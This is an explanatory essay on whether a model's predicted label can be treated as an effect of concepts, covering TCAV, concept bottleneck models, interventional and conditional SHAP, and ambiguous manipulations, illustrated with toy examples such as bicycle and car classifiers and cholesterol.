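# Can a model's predicted label be treated as an effect of concepts extracted from its inputs?

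## What does it mean to say that a concept caused a prediction?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms that people use. If an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra", the explanation might be the stripes; if it labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", the explanation might be fluid in the lung. Researchers turned to concepts because raw inputs make poor explanations. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) point out in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* that a single pixel may contribute very little to a prediction, while a pattern across many pixels contributes a lot. A concept can be an object, a body part such as a curved beak, a texture, or something as diffuse as night-time.

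"The model predicted 'zebra' because of the stripes" is a causal claim. Many methods that produce such explanations establish something weaker, such as that the concept and the label tend to occur together. Whether the causal claim is true depends on what "cause" means and on which of several things "concept" refers to.

### The model and its two labels

Once trained, a model is a fixed function f that takes an input X, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text, and returns a predicted label Ŷ = f(X). The true label Y, such as a bird's actual species or the actual grade of a patient's arthritis, may differ from Ŷ.

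The true label and the predicted label, Ŷ, stand in different causal relations to the input. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, observe that the input always causes the prediction but that it rarely makes sense to treat it as a cause of the true label. For example, an X-ray image does not cause arthritis. Usually, the state of the world causes the image. When somebody intends to write a 7, the intention causes a hand movement that leaves an image of a 7, so the true label comes before the pixels. The model then computes Ŷ from the pixels.

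A property can therefore cause a prediction without causing the thing predicted. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which swelling is closely correlated with osteoarthritis of the knee, but inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause the disease. A model could still use swelling to predict the disease quite well. It might then be true that swelling caused the model to predict arthritis, even though swelling does not cause arthritis. Only claims about what caused a prediction are at issue here.

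Causal claims about the step from an input X to the predicted label Ŷ have a practical advantage, because anyone who has the model can test them directly by feeding it an input and observing the output. Such direct experiments are generally not possible for the step from the world to X, which involves streets, weather, lenses and camera software.

### Where the concepts come from

A *depicted concept*, C, is a property of the scene that the input records, such as the presence of a car in a photographed street. An *extracted concept*, Ĉ = h(X), is a value that a person or a program works out from the input to report C, such as the entry "car: yes" in a table of annotations. Ĉ and C can disagree. Also, h and f both start from the same X, which complicates any claim that Ĉ caused Ŷ. An *internal concept variable*, M, is a part of the model's computation that researchers take to stand for the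 concept. Which of these an explanation refers to depends a good deal on how its makers obtained the concept.

In **human annotation**, people look at each input and record which concepts it shows. For knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used ten features that radiologists had scored in each image, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For 11,788 bird photographs, they used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird annotations were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. This cleans up the errors, but the resulting label describes the species rather than the individual photograph.

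Annotating every image is expensive, so researchers often use a vision-language model instead. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. Either a program turns the image and a phrase such as "striped wings" into two lists of numbers and computes how similar they are, or the researcher asks the model whether the concept is present. A language model may also supply the list of concepts by describing what would help to recognise each class. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) counts labelling by language model as supervised learning, because the model only takes over part of the annotator's job. On some tasks, however, Debole and colleagues found that the machine's labels differed considerably from expert annotation, even where experts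 had written the descriptions of the concepts.

**A classifier trained on the model's activations.** Activations are the numbers that a layer inside the model produces for a given input. A small classifier that tries to read a concept off them goes by the name of a probe. The best-known method of this family is TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced. It works like this:

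1. An analyst collects example images of the concept, say striped things, and a set of random images. (Some of the original experiments used only 30 pictures.)
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets. The direction v at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each image x of a class, say zebras, the analyst computes S(x), the rate at which the model's "zebra" output rises as the activations move a tiny step along v.
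4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is greater than 0.

If the output rises along the stripe direction for 80 of 100 zebra images, the score is 0.8. The score uses only the sign of S(x), so a tiny sensitivity counts as much as a large one. Any set of pictures, even unrelated ones, will yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

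**Unsupervised discovery** finds concepts that nobody has named beforehand. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) describes an early method that segments the images of a class, groups segments that an image network represents similarly, discards outliers and ranks the groups by their TCAV scores. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so it becomes a candidate concept for "police van".

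More recent work often uses sparse autoencoders. As Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active for any one input. Each feature is a candidate for a concept, but someone still has to work out what it represents, and it may not match a concept neatly. For example, "striped belly" can split into one feature that responds to stripes and another that responds to bellies. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) also note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that the same autoencoder can recover very different concepts from the same data when training starts from a different random seed.

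A **concept bottleneck model** has the concepts built in, whereas the methods so far can be applied to a finished model from outside. One part scores the input for each concept on a fixed list, and another computes the label only from those scores. Koh and colleagues trained such models on the knee X-rays and the birds. Training needs examples with concept labels, but afterwards the model produces the scores itself. If a radiologist sees that what the model scored as a bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that score, and the predicted grade may change. The extracted concept Ĉ is therefore also an internal variable M, since the model computes its prediction from it. The concept depicted in the input is still separate from both, and Koh and colleagues stress that their edits act on the predicted concept in the model, "not on that concept in reality".

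*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) lists the cost of concept labels as one of three main limitations of the standard design. This cost is one reason bottlenecks now often get their training labels from a vision-language model. Practitioners freely combine different ways of obtaining concepts.

### The causal vocabulary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) summarises the interventionist view developed by the philosopher James Woodward. On this view, C causes E if some manipulation of C that affects E only through C would change E or its probability. Explaining an outcome then means stating how it would have differed if its causes had been different. Birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not get pregnant, because he would not have got pregnant without them either.

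Sani and colleagues apply this view to prediction algorithms. For them, explaining Ŷ means finding the human-readable features that make a difference to it. Stating this precisely requires eight terms, most of which are easier to understand through an example simpler than a neural network.

A **structural causal model** is a set of equations, one for each variable to be explained, that give the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and, usually, of noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill, without noise:

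- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other causes are 1 for yes and 0 for no. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. The equations have a direction, so turning the knob changes the meat, but swapping the meat for a well-done piece doesn't change the knob.

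An **intervention**, written with the **do-operator** as do(Flame = 1), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. It replaces the equation for Flame with "Flame = 1" and leaves the other equations unchanged. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3, because an intervention changes only the variable it sets and those downstream of it.

A **counterfactual** concerns a particular case. For example, this evening's steak came out well done, but it would have been rare if the flame had been low. We work this out by keeping this evening's conditions (the gas was connected, the knob was at 3 and the meat was on), replacing the equation for the flame with one that sets it to low, and solving again.

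An **average effect** concerns many cases together. Suppose that half the grills in a park have the meat on, and at the other half it is waiting on a plate. Setting every flame to high gives an average of 1.5 on the meat scale, and setting every flame to low gives 0.5, so the average effect of high against low is 1. For the grills with meat on the difference is 2, and for the rest it is 0, which the average conceals. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, carry the definition over to classifiers. For a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0), and with E for the average over images, the concept effect is

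E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)].

In their structural causal model, the concepts and noise produce the image, and the image produces the output Ŷ. The intervention therefore acts on the scene or on the process that makes the image, and affects Ŷ through the pixels.

A **confounder** is a common cause that makes two things go together even if neither affects the other. Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so seeing the needle drop is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing it down is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes this as the difference between conditioning on a reading and conditioning on do(reading). In Park's example, three of four people with earrings wear a necklace, compared with one of four people without earrings, but putting on earrings does not cause someone to wear a necklace. Dressing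 up leads people to wear both, and among dressed-up people, the share with a necklace is the same with earrings as without.

An effect is **identifiable** if the available data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. For example, a log of barometer readings and storms is consistent with the barometer causing storms, but also with something unrecorded causing both. A longer log would not distinguish between these explanations. Adding a record of air pressure could, if we assume that pressure is the only common cause, because we could then compare how often storms occurred on days with the same pressure but different barometer readings.

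**Positivity** is the requirement that every value of the supposed cause occurs in every group of cases being compared. A faultless barometer's readings violate it because they are always the same on days of equal pressure. Sani and colleagues make a closely related assumption about concepts when they exclude cases in which one concept fixes the value of another. For example, if birds had black throats exactly when they had black crowns, no photograph would show one without the other.

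**Consistency** requires that setting a variable to a given value produce the same outcome however it is set. For example, a cook can get a low flame on the grill by turning the knob down or by lighting kerosene. If the meat comes out rare both ways, do(Flame = 1) has a definite result. If the kerosene chars the outside, the effect of a low flame depends on how the cook produced it, so do(Flame = 1) has no single result until someone specifies the method.

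### A street with cars and bicycles

Goyal and colleagues illustrate their definition with a classifier that recognises bicycles. In its training images, bicycles and cars tend to appear together, with a correlation of 0.8, but the classifier does not rely on the cars. A small version with round numbers has 100 street images:

| What the image shows | Number of images | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
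| A bicycle and a car | 45 | bicycle |
| A bicycle, no car | 5 | bicycle |
| A car, no bicycle | 5 | no bicycle |
| Neither | 45 | no bicycle |

These counts reproduce the correlation of 0.8 between the two depicted concepts. The model's task is to detect bicycles, and it outputs "bicycle" exactly when the image contains one, so the predicted label Ŷ matches the true label Y on all 100 images.

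## If the concept and the prediction are both computed from the same input, can one cause the other?

Suppose a separate car detector correctly marks each of the 100 street images "car: yes" or "car: no". The bicycle classifier outputs "bicycle" for 45 of the 50 images marked "yes" and for 5 of the 50 marked "no". Both programs start from the pixels and neither receives the other's output, so the marks do not influence the labels. An analyst who has only the marks and labels might well suspect that they do.

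### The input as a common cause

Three equations describe the situation:

- X = a random image from the collection
- Ĉ = h(X), the detector's mark
- Ŷ = f(X), the classifier's label

Ĉ does not appear in the equation for Ŷ, so the causal graph is Ĉ ← X → Ŷ, with no arrow from the mark to the label. The input is a confounder, like the air pressure behind the barometer reading and the storm. The intervention do(Ĉ = c) replaces the second equation with "Ĉ = c" and leaves the other two alone. The label still comes from f(X), and X still has the same distribution, so

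P(Ŷ = y | do(Ĉ = c)) = P(f(X) = y) = P(Ŷ = y).

The result does not depend on c, which means that the effect of Ĉ on Ŷ is exactly zero. Observing that Ĉ = c is different, because it picks out certain images:

P(Ŷ = y | Ĉ = c) = P(f(X) = y | h(X) = c).

The probability that the classifier outputs "bicycle" is 0.9 if an image is marked "yes" for the concept and 0.1 if it is marked "no". Overwriting all the marks with "yes" doesn't change the pixels, so the classifier still outputs "bicycle" for the same 50 images.

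The proof also works for a bicycle detector, whose marks would agree with the classifier's labels on all 100 images. Overwriting those marks would not change the labels either, although this classifier plainly responds to bicycles. The effect is zero because the classifier never receives the annotation we intervened on, so the result is not evidence about what the classifier relies on.

*DiConStruct* (2024), which describes a method for explaining models through concepts, points out that the input X is the only possible cause of the predicted label Ŷ, so no unobserved factor can confound the effect of X on Ŷ. But X does confound the relationship between the extracted concepts Ĉ and Ŷ, because both are computed from it.

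### Why adjusting for the input does not help

The usual remedy for a confounder is to compare cases that agree on it, such as days with equal air pressure. Applied to the input, the remedy is the formula

E[Ŷ | do(Ĉ = c)] = Σₓ E[Ŷ | Ĉ = c, X = x] · P(X = x).

For every image x, this requires the average prediction among cases with exactly those pixels and the mark "yes", and the same average for the mark "no". But h gives each image only one mark, so one of the two groups is always empty. Positivity therefore fails for every image, and collecting more images doesn't help because h gives each new one only one mark too.

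If human annotators sometimes make mistakes, they may mark the concept as present in one copy of an image and absent in another. We can then compare the model's predictions for the two copies, but the difference is zero because identical pixels produce identical labels. Adjusting for the input X therefore either leaves no data to compare or gives the answer we already had.

Researchers who study how texts affect readers also face this problem. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) consider whether polite emails get faster replies. The topic of an email may affect both its tone and the reply time, so the analysis has to adjust for topic. Adjusting for the whole text would include the topic, but the text also determines whether the email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is either 0 or 1. Gui and Veitch therefore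 discard the part of the text that depends on the tone alone and adjust for the rest. This works only if the rest leaves the tone uncertain and readers perceive the tone that the writer intended.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, quantify the failure. If R is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when guessing the attribute from the information used for adjustment, then the share of documents for which the attribute's probability lies between α and 1 − α is at most R/α. For example, if the best possible classifier is wrong 1% of the time, at most 10% of documents have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Including more information captures more confounders, but it also makes the attribute easier to guess. For product reviews, Neubrander et al. hide words such as "loved" and "hated" before computing what to adjust for. They don't remove everything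 that predicts the attribute, because confounders predict it too. Films, for instance, may get more negative reviews than books and also sell differently.

Both studies concern a reader's response, which can vary even when the text does not, whereas a fixed model's prediction depends only on the text. Gui and Veitch warn that a statistical model of the outcome may ignore the attribute and use only the text. If the outcome is f(X), this is not a mistake, because the text already determines the outcome. Their question about emails still makes sense because a writer chooses the tone before the text exists. We can likewise ask how a model's prediction would change if the writer had chosen a different tone.

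### Changing what the input depicts

Goyal and colleagues defined the concept effect for the depicted concept C, in the graph C → X → Ŷ. Ĉ is only a measurement of C taken from X. For example, one could intervene on C by adding a car to the street, or removing one, before the photo is taken, which would change the input the classifier receives.

In the framework of Bjøru and colleagues, the named concepts and a set of unnamed factors, such as the background, together produce the input, so the concepts cause the prediction indirectly. The framework assumes that the unnamed factors are independent of the concepts, because otherwise holding them fixed while changing a concept would misrepresent what happens to the image. It also assumes that the list of concepts is rich enough to expose at least part of the model's decision logic, and that the analyst knows how the concepts affect each other.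 In their model of celebrity photographs, for example, making a person older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, and both of these affect the pixels too. Bjøru and colleagues concede that data alone, even from experiments, cannot determine the exact equations that link the concepts. The analyst has to supply them from knowledge of the domain or, for counterfactuals, settle for a range of possible answers. If the analyst has only Ĉ, then Ĉ must measure C well enough.

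A benchmark can be designed so that concepts do cause the input. In *LIBERTy* (2026), a structural causal model sets the concepts, a language model writes a text from them, and the model under study classifies the text. Researchers can then compare an explanation with the concepts' actual effect, both for single texts and on average. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) also places causes upstream of the input, but they are factors that an image-generating model has learned without labels. Changing a factor changes the image and can change the classifier's output, which makes the factor a cause of the output, but the factor may not correspond to a recognizable concept such as a car.

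For the street images, let us assume that both detectors are faultless, that the classifier goes on responding only to bicycles, and that adding or removing a car neither hides nor brings a bicycle. We then get the following differences in the share of images with the label "bicycle":

| Comparison | Car | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Images marked "yes" against images marked "no" | 0.8 | 1 |
| Setting every mark to "yes" against setting every mark to "no" | 0 | 0 |
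| Putting the object in every street against removing it from every street | 0 | 1 |

Only the last row distinguishes the object the classifier responds to from the one that merely accompanies it. We can learn from it whether the label would have changed if the scene had been different, but not how the classifier gets from the pixels to the label.

### Changing a variable inside the model

Ĉ and an internal concept variable M are both functions of the input, but M can cause the prediction because the model uses M, and not Ĉ, to compute its output. If M = g(X) and Ŷ = k(M), the graph is X → M → Ŷ, and do(M = m) gives the output k(m), which may differ from k(g(X)). A log of ordinary runs still has the positivity problem, since each input always produces the same M. But a researcher with access to the model can overwrite M and rerun the rest of the computation to see how the output depends on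 M while the input stays the same.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, build a network in which the path through M is certain to exist. They take a trained model and turn its last hidden layer into one vector per concept. A new output stage receives only these vectors, and any randomness in it is independent of what comes earlier, so no hidden common cause can link the concept vectors to the output. They state that the effects they measure are the network's own concept-to-output effects and not effects of the input. The network only approximates the model it started from, so an effect in one may not exist in the other.

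An ordinary network isn't designed so that M lies on the path from input to prediction, and a probe that reads the concept off the activations can't show whether it does. According to *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023), activations can contain both information that affects the prediction and correlated information that does not. When the researchers switched off concepts that existing methods had found in the language models BERT and T5, the predictions often hardly changed.

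*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses some requests. Activations at one layer may predict refusals accurately, but this could be because an earlier layer encodes a different concept that causes both the activations and the refusals. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, they do affect refusals under the conditions of the test. That does not show that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompts.

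Sani and colleagues draw arrows from annotated features to the prediction even though they accept that the prediction is computed from the pixels. To justify this, they assume that a simpler function of high-level features approximates f. They hope that an accurate bird classifier internally represents traits such as wing shape. They describe the resulting graph as "an intentionally coarse approximation". An arrow from Ĉ to Ŷ in such a graph is shorthand for an arrow from something the model computes, and it is justified only to the extent that the annotation stands for what the model computes.

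Evidence that a depicted concept affects the label does not show that an internal variable does, or vice versa. Suppose a researcher has named a unit inside the classifier "car", but it responds to asphalt. Raising its value might make the label "bicycle" more likely, even if parking a car on a street where plenty of asphalt is already visible has no effect on the label. Conversely, removing a bicycle from the scene may change the label even though overwriting the unit named "bicycle" does not, because the classifier recognises bicycles through other units. To support the whole chain C → X → M → Ŷ, a researcher would have to show that changing the scene changes M and that this particular change in M changes the label.

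### When the concept is itself an input

The common-cause argument does not apply to a model that receives human-readable features directly. For example, a street classifier might take a form with two entries, "bicycle" and "car", instead of an image. Overwriting an entry changes the model's input, so it can change the label.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the true features of an object from the formal inputs, which are the values given to the algorithm. The two normally match. Intervening on a formal input changes the value the algorithm receives but not the object's true feature. To work out the effect on the output, we only need to know that the inputs cause the output, not how the true features affect each other.

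They use this distinction to settle a dispute about SHAP, a popular explanation method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP divides the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output among the features. It reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change in the expected output when its turn comes. To compute an expected output, the method needs values for the features that it has not yet revealed. If T is the set of revealed features, there are two options:

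- **Conditional:** E[f(x_T, X_rest) | X_T = x_T] takes the missing values from cases that share the revealed ones.
- **Interventional, or marginal:** E[f(x_T, X_rest)] takes them from all cases.

Janzing and colleagues show that the interventional version equals E[Ŷ | do(X_T = x_T)].

Suppose that the classifier with the two-entry form outputs 1 for "bicycle" and 0 otherwise, ignoring the car entry. Its average output over the 100 streets is 0.5. For a street with both a bicycle and a car, the output is 1, so the two entries share a credit of 0.5. On the conditional version, revealing the car first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, and revealing it after the bicycle adds nothing. The car gets the average of these two changes, 0.2, and the bicycle gets the remaining 0.3. On the interventional version, the car gets 0 and the bicycle gets 0.5. In an example from Janzing and colleagues,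 two entries always agree and the model ignores one of them, but the conditional version still gives the ignored entry half the credit.

They also tested linear models, where the interventional values came closer to the correct answer. But they defined the correct answer as the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average. This definition already favours the interventional values because it counts only how the formula uses a feature.

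Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the two versions a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They object that the interventional version feeds the model unrealistic inputs. If a model has three features and the third is always the product of the other two, explaining its output for the values 2, 3 and 6 may require evaluating it at 2, 3 and −1. No such input appeared in training, but the model's output for it still affects the explanation. Other researchers have exploited this by building models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on artificial ones, so that the explanation makes them look fair.

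The conditional version has its own difficulties, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. It requires a further model of how the features depend on each other, and adding an exact copy of one feature can change the credit given to the others even if no prediction changes. But crediting a feature that the model does not use is sometimes useful. For example, a lending model might use an applicant's neighbourhood but not the entry for race, and an auditor may want the explanation to include race.

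The interventional answer is still correct when the inputs are unrealistic, because the model has a definite output at 2, 3 and −1 that anyone can compute. The answer is less useful, though, because such cases may never come up. The documentation of *shapr* (2025), a software package for the conditional version, describes the output for implausible combinations as having little practical relevance. Recent work tends to match the version to the question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the interventional version for debugging and causal reasoning, and the conditional one for predictive importance in the data as they occur. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also prefers the conditional version for finding which features carry information about a prediction, though it notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation,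 default to the marginal one.

Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about what caused a prediction, but it concerns a model's formal inputs. An image classifier's formal inputs are pixels, so there is no "car" input to overwrite.

### An effect on the prediction and an effect in the world

Even where there is such an entry, something that affects the prediction may not affect the thing predicted. For example, a model may use swelling to predict arthritis, although the swelling does not cause the arthritis.

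Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when the step from one to the other is legitimate. They set a feature to 1 and then to 0, keep all other features as they are, and average the difference in the model's output over the data. They prove that this average is non-zero for exactly the direct causes of the real outcome if four conditions hold:

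1. The data include all the relevant variables.
2. No feature is an effect of the outcome.
3. The model reproduces the probability of the outcome given the features exactly.
4. The data show exactly the statistical independences that the causal graph implies, so that no effects happen to cancel out.

Suppose a model predicts drownings from data that include ice-cream sales, and hot weather increases both sales and drownings. If the data also include temperature and the other conditions hold, the sales figure does not affect the prediction. If temperature is missing, sales act as a proxy for it and do affect the prediction. Cheng and colleagues accept proxies as substitutes for the missing cause when explaining a model, although banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings.

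In simulations with 40 to 80 variables, the features with non-zero effects matched the true direct causes almost perfectly when nothing was hidden. With six hidden causes that had no link to any recorded feature, the agreement fell to about 70%. In the same study, a logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost of car insurance claims with 98.6% accuracy. In the logistic regression, the six features with the largest effects all represented direct causes of the cost. In the random forest, measures of accident severity ranked fourth and fifth, although severity was not a direct cause. The two models' predictions therefore had different causes, even though both models were predicting the same cost.

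The second condition is a serious obstacle in medicine, where features are often signs of the disease, as pneumonia can cause fluid in the lung. Cheng and colleagues suggest that image classification can meet the condition if the outcome is the label an annotator assigns, because the annotator works from the image. A non-zero effect then points to a cause of the annotator's label, not necessarily a cause of the disease.

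*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of effect in small artificial datasets with known causal structure. When the outcome causes a feature, TreeSHAP gives that feature a lot of credit, even though changing it would not change the outcome. Conversely, if one feature affects the outcome only through a second one, the predictor can use the second alone. The first then receives little credit, although changing it in the world would change the outcome considerably.

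## Is "changing the concept" a single, well-defined change?

Adding a car to an image of a street means adding a particular car, which may be red or white, near or far, fully visible or half hidden behind a van. Thousands of different images share the concept value "car: yes". If the model's output differs among them, there is no single answer to what it would output if there were a car until someone specifies which car and how it appears.

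Let q(x | c) be the probability of ending up with image x when we set the concept to c, with q equal to 0 for every image that lacks this value. The average output is then

E[f(X) | do(C = c)] = Σₓ f(x) · q(x | c).

This average is the same for every choice of q only if f gives the same output for all inputs with the value c. If two images with cars get different outputs, a q that always picks the first and a q that always picks the second will give different averages. The condition on f is the consistency requirement, applied to concepts instead of flames. In the definition by Goyal and colleagues, the process that produces the images supplies q, so the concept effect is a definite number, but it depends on that process as well as on the model.

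### A red car and a white car

Suppose a second bicycle classifier does react to cars. For one street without a car, its score for "bicycle" is 0.5. Adding a red car raises the score to 0.9, while adding a white one instead lowers it to 0.2.

| Share of added cars that are red | Average score with a car | Effect of adding a car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| 5 in 10 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
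| 9 in 10 | 0.83 | +0.33 |

All three rows are correct for the same model and the same street. Two laboratories that took their car images from different photo libraries could report opposite effects without either making a mistake.

"No car" has the same problem. Taking a car out of a photograph means putting something in its place, which could be bare asphalt, a parked van or a bicycle that the car was hiding.

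Sometimes the choice affects the score but not the label. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.6, and the classifier output "bicycle" for any score above 0.5, every mix of red and white cars would give the same label.

### Total cholesterol

The problem is older than concept-based explanation. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower cholesterol. The researchers don't know that cholesterol includes both LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give conflicting results.

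In the worked version, LDL and HDL are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" if exactly one of them is high. The risk of heart disease is then 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. The risk in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting the total to "medium" could greatly raise or lower that risk, depending on which kind is high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

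A randomised trial doesn't remove the ambiguity. It measures the effect of the particular drug or diet used, but its data can't show whether another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would affect the heart differently. Likewise, if all the added cars are red, choosing at random which streets receive one doesn't show what adding a car of another colour would do.

Spirtes and Scheines also describe a case in which the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. Setting the total to "medium" then has a definite effect on heart disease, however one does it. But it has no definite effect on a second disease that HDL alone causes. Whether a manipulation is ambiguous therefore depends on which outcome one is explaining. So "car" may be a good variable for explaining one classifier and a bad one for explaining another trained on the same images.

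If manipulations can be ambiguous, we can also infer less from recorded data. In the first cholesterol example, a search algorithm that assumes manipulations are unambiguous will report that total cholesterol has no effect on the disease that HDL causes. Without that assumption, it returns "can't tell". This is safer, because raising total cholesterol by raising HDL would make the disease much more likely.

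Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lost in Aggregation* that every causal claim about an aggregate presupposes a distribution over its components, even if nobody states it. For instance, when economists estimate the effect of years of education on wages, it matters which years are added, unless an extra year of kindergarten raises wages as much as an extra year of high school, which is hard to believe.

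They also simulate a total with two components, where one unit of the first adds 1 to the outcome and one unit of the second adds 2. If we raise the total by one unit and split the increase evenly, the outcome rises by 1.5. But we could get the same one-unit increase by raising the first component by 2 and lowering the second by 1, which leaves the outcome unchanged, or by lowering the first by 2 and raising the second by 3, which adds 4. The effect of the total can therefore lie well outside the range of the components' effects. A concept such as "amount of traffic", which adds up cars and lorries, could behave the same way.

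### Images that have the same effect

We could also start from the outcome and look for the variable that makes interventions unambiguous. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) does this for anything that responds to images, such as a person or a neuron. In the paper's main example, a horizontal bar in the image makes a certain behaviour more likely. A hidden factor also makes the behaviour more likely and puts a vertical bar in the image. Both bars predict the behaviour, but drawing a vertical bar into an image would not change the behaviour.

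They sort the images in two ways:

- Two images are in the same **observational class** if the behaviour is equally probable when we *see* either of them.
- Two images are in the same **causal class** if the behaviour is equally probable when we *replace* the current image with either of them and leave the rest of the world alone.

Adding a vertical bar changes an image's observational class but not its causal class. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, except in cases with probability zero, each causal class consists of one or more whole observational classes, so one experiment per observational class is enough to find the causal classes. They define the *visual cause* of the behaviour as the variable that records an image's causal class. Setting this variable is unambiguous because, by definition, all images with the same value have the same effect.

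In the special case of a fixed model, nothing confounds the input and the prediction, as Sani and colleagues note, so seeing an image x and inserting it both lead to the output f(x). The observational and causal classes therefore coincide, and each class consists of all the inputs that receive the same output. Chalupka and colleagues remark that seeing a barometer's reading may well cause us to pack an umbrella. The model similarly responds to an image regardless of what produced it.

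This makes the causal classes easy to find, but they explain very little. The visual cause of the label "bicycle" is membership in the set of images that the model labels "bicycle". Chalupka and colleagues also train a program to change an image's causal class with as small an edit as possible. In their experiment with the bars, its failure rate fell from almost 40% to about 6% over twenty rounds of training. Sani and colleagues object that, for a fixed model, such a program would only find the smallest pixel edit that changes the output, and the edit might not correspond to anything we could name, such as a part of a bird.

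Setting a concept to a given value is unambiguous for a model exactly when all inputs with that value produce the same output. Human concepts usually don't meet this condition, and if the output is a score with many decimal places, hardly any everyday concept will meet it exactly.

### Confounding that comes from aggregation

Whether a relationship is confounded can depend on the choice of q. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) describes two identical shops that each sell two products. The owners want to know how total revenue depends on the total number of items sold. If the first product costs 10 and the second costs 2, and their sales are independent and vary equally, each additional item in past records goes with 6 more in revenue on average.

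The owner of shop A changes total sales while keeping the product mix that usually goes with each total. Revenue changes by 6 per item, as it does in the records. The owner of shop B uses advertising to change sales of only the second product, and revenue changes by 2 per item. In the records, higher totals usually include more of the expensive first product, but B's intervention doesn't change sales of that product. If we call a relationship confounded when the observed association differs from the result of intervening, total sales and revenue are confounded in shop B but not in shop A. The two shops have the same records, and neither has a hidden common cause.

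Zhu and colleagues prove that shop A's method always works if the underlying variables are unconfounded. This method, which they call the *natural* realisation, sets the total to a value by drawing the details from the cases in which that value normally occurs. But when the underlying variables are confounded, some choices of details make the totals look unconfounded, so a match between observed and interventional averages does not rule out a hidden common cause.

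Applied to images, the natural realisation has an awkward consequence. Input and prediction are unconfounded, so the result holds for any concept. If we set q(x | c) = P(X = x | C = c), we get

E[f(X) | do(C = c)] = E[Ŷ | C = c],

and every association becomes an effect. For the original bicycle classifier, which ignores cars, the effect of a car would then be 0.8, the same as the observed difference between streets with and without one. "Adding a car" in this sense means swapping the whole street for a random street with a car, which usually brings a bicycle with it.

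Tsao and colleagues object that setting a variable in this way means waiting until the desired value comes up, which is sampling, not an experiment. Chalupka and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an intervention on the visual cause more strictly, as a change to the image that gives this feature the new value while the other predictive features keep theirs. They concede that this is sometimes impossible. So "adding a car" is a definite change only if we state what kind of car we add and what stays the same, such as the bicycles and the background.

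### Does the input leave the concept anything to do?

A stronger philosophical objection starts from the fact that we can compute the output once we know every pixel. Learning that the picture contains a car then tells us nothing more about it, so it may seem that only the pixels cause the output.

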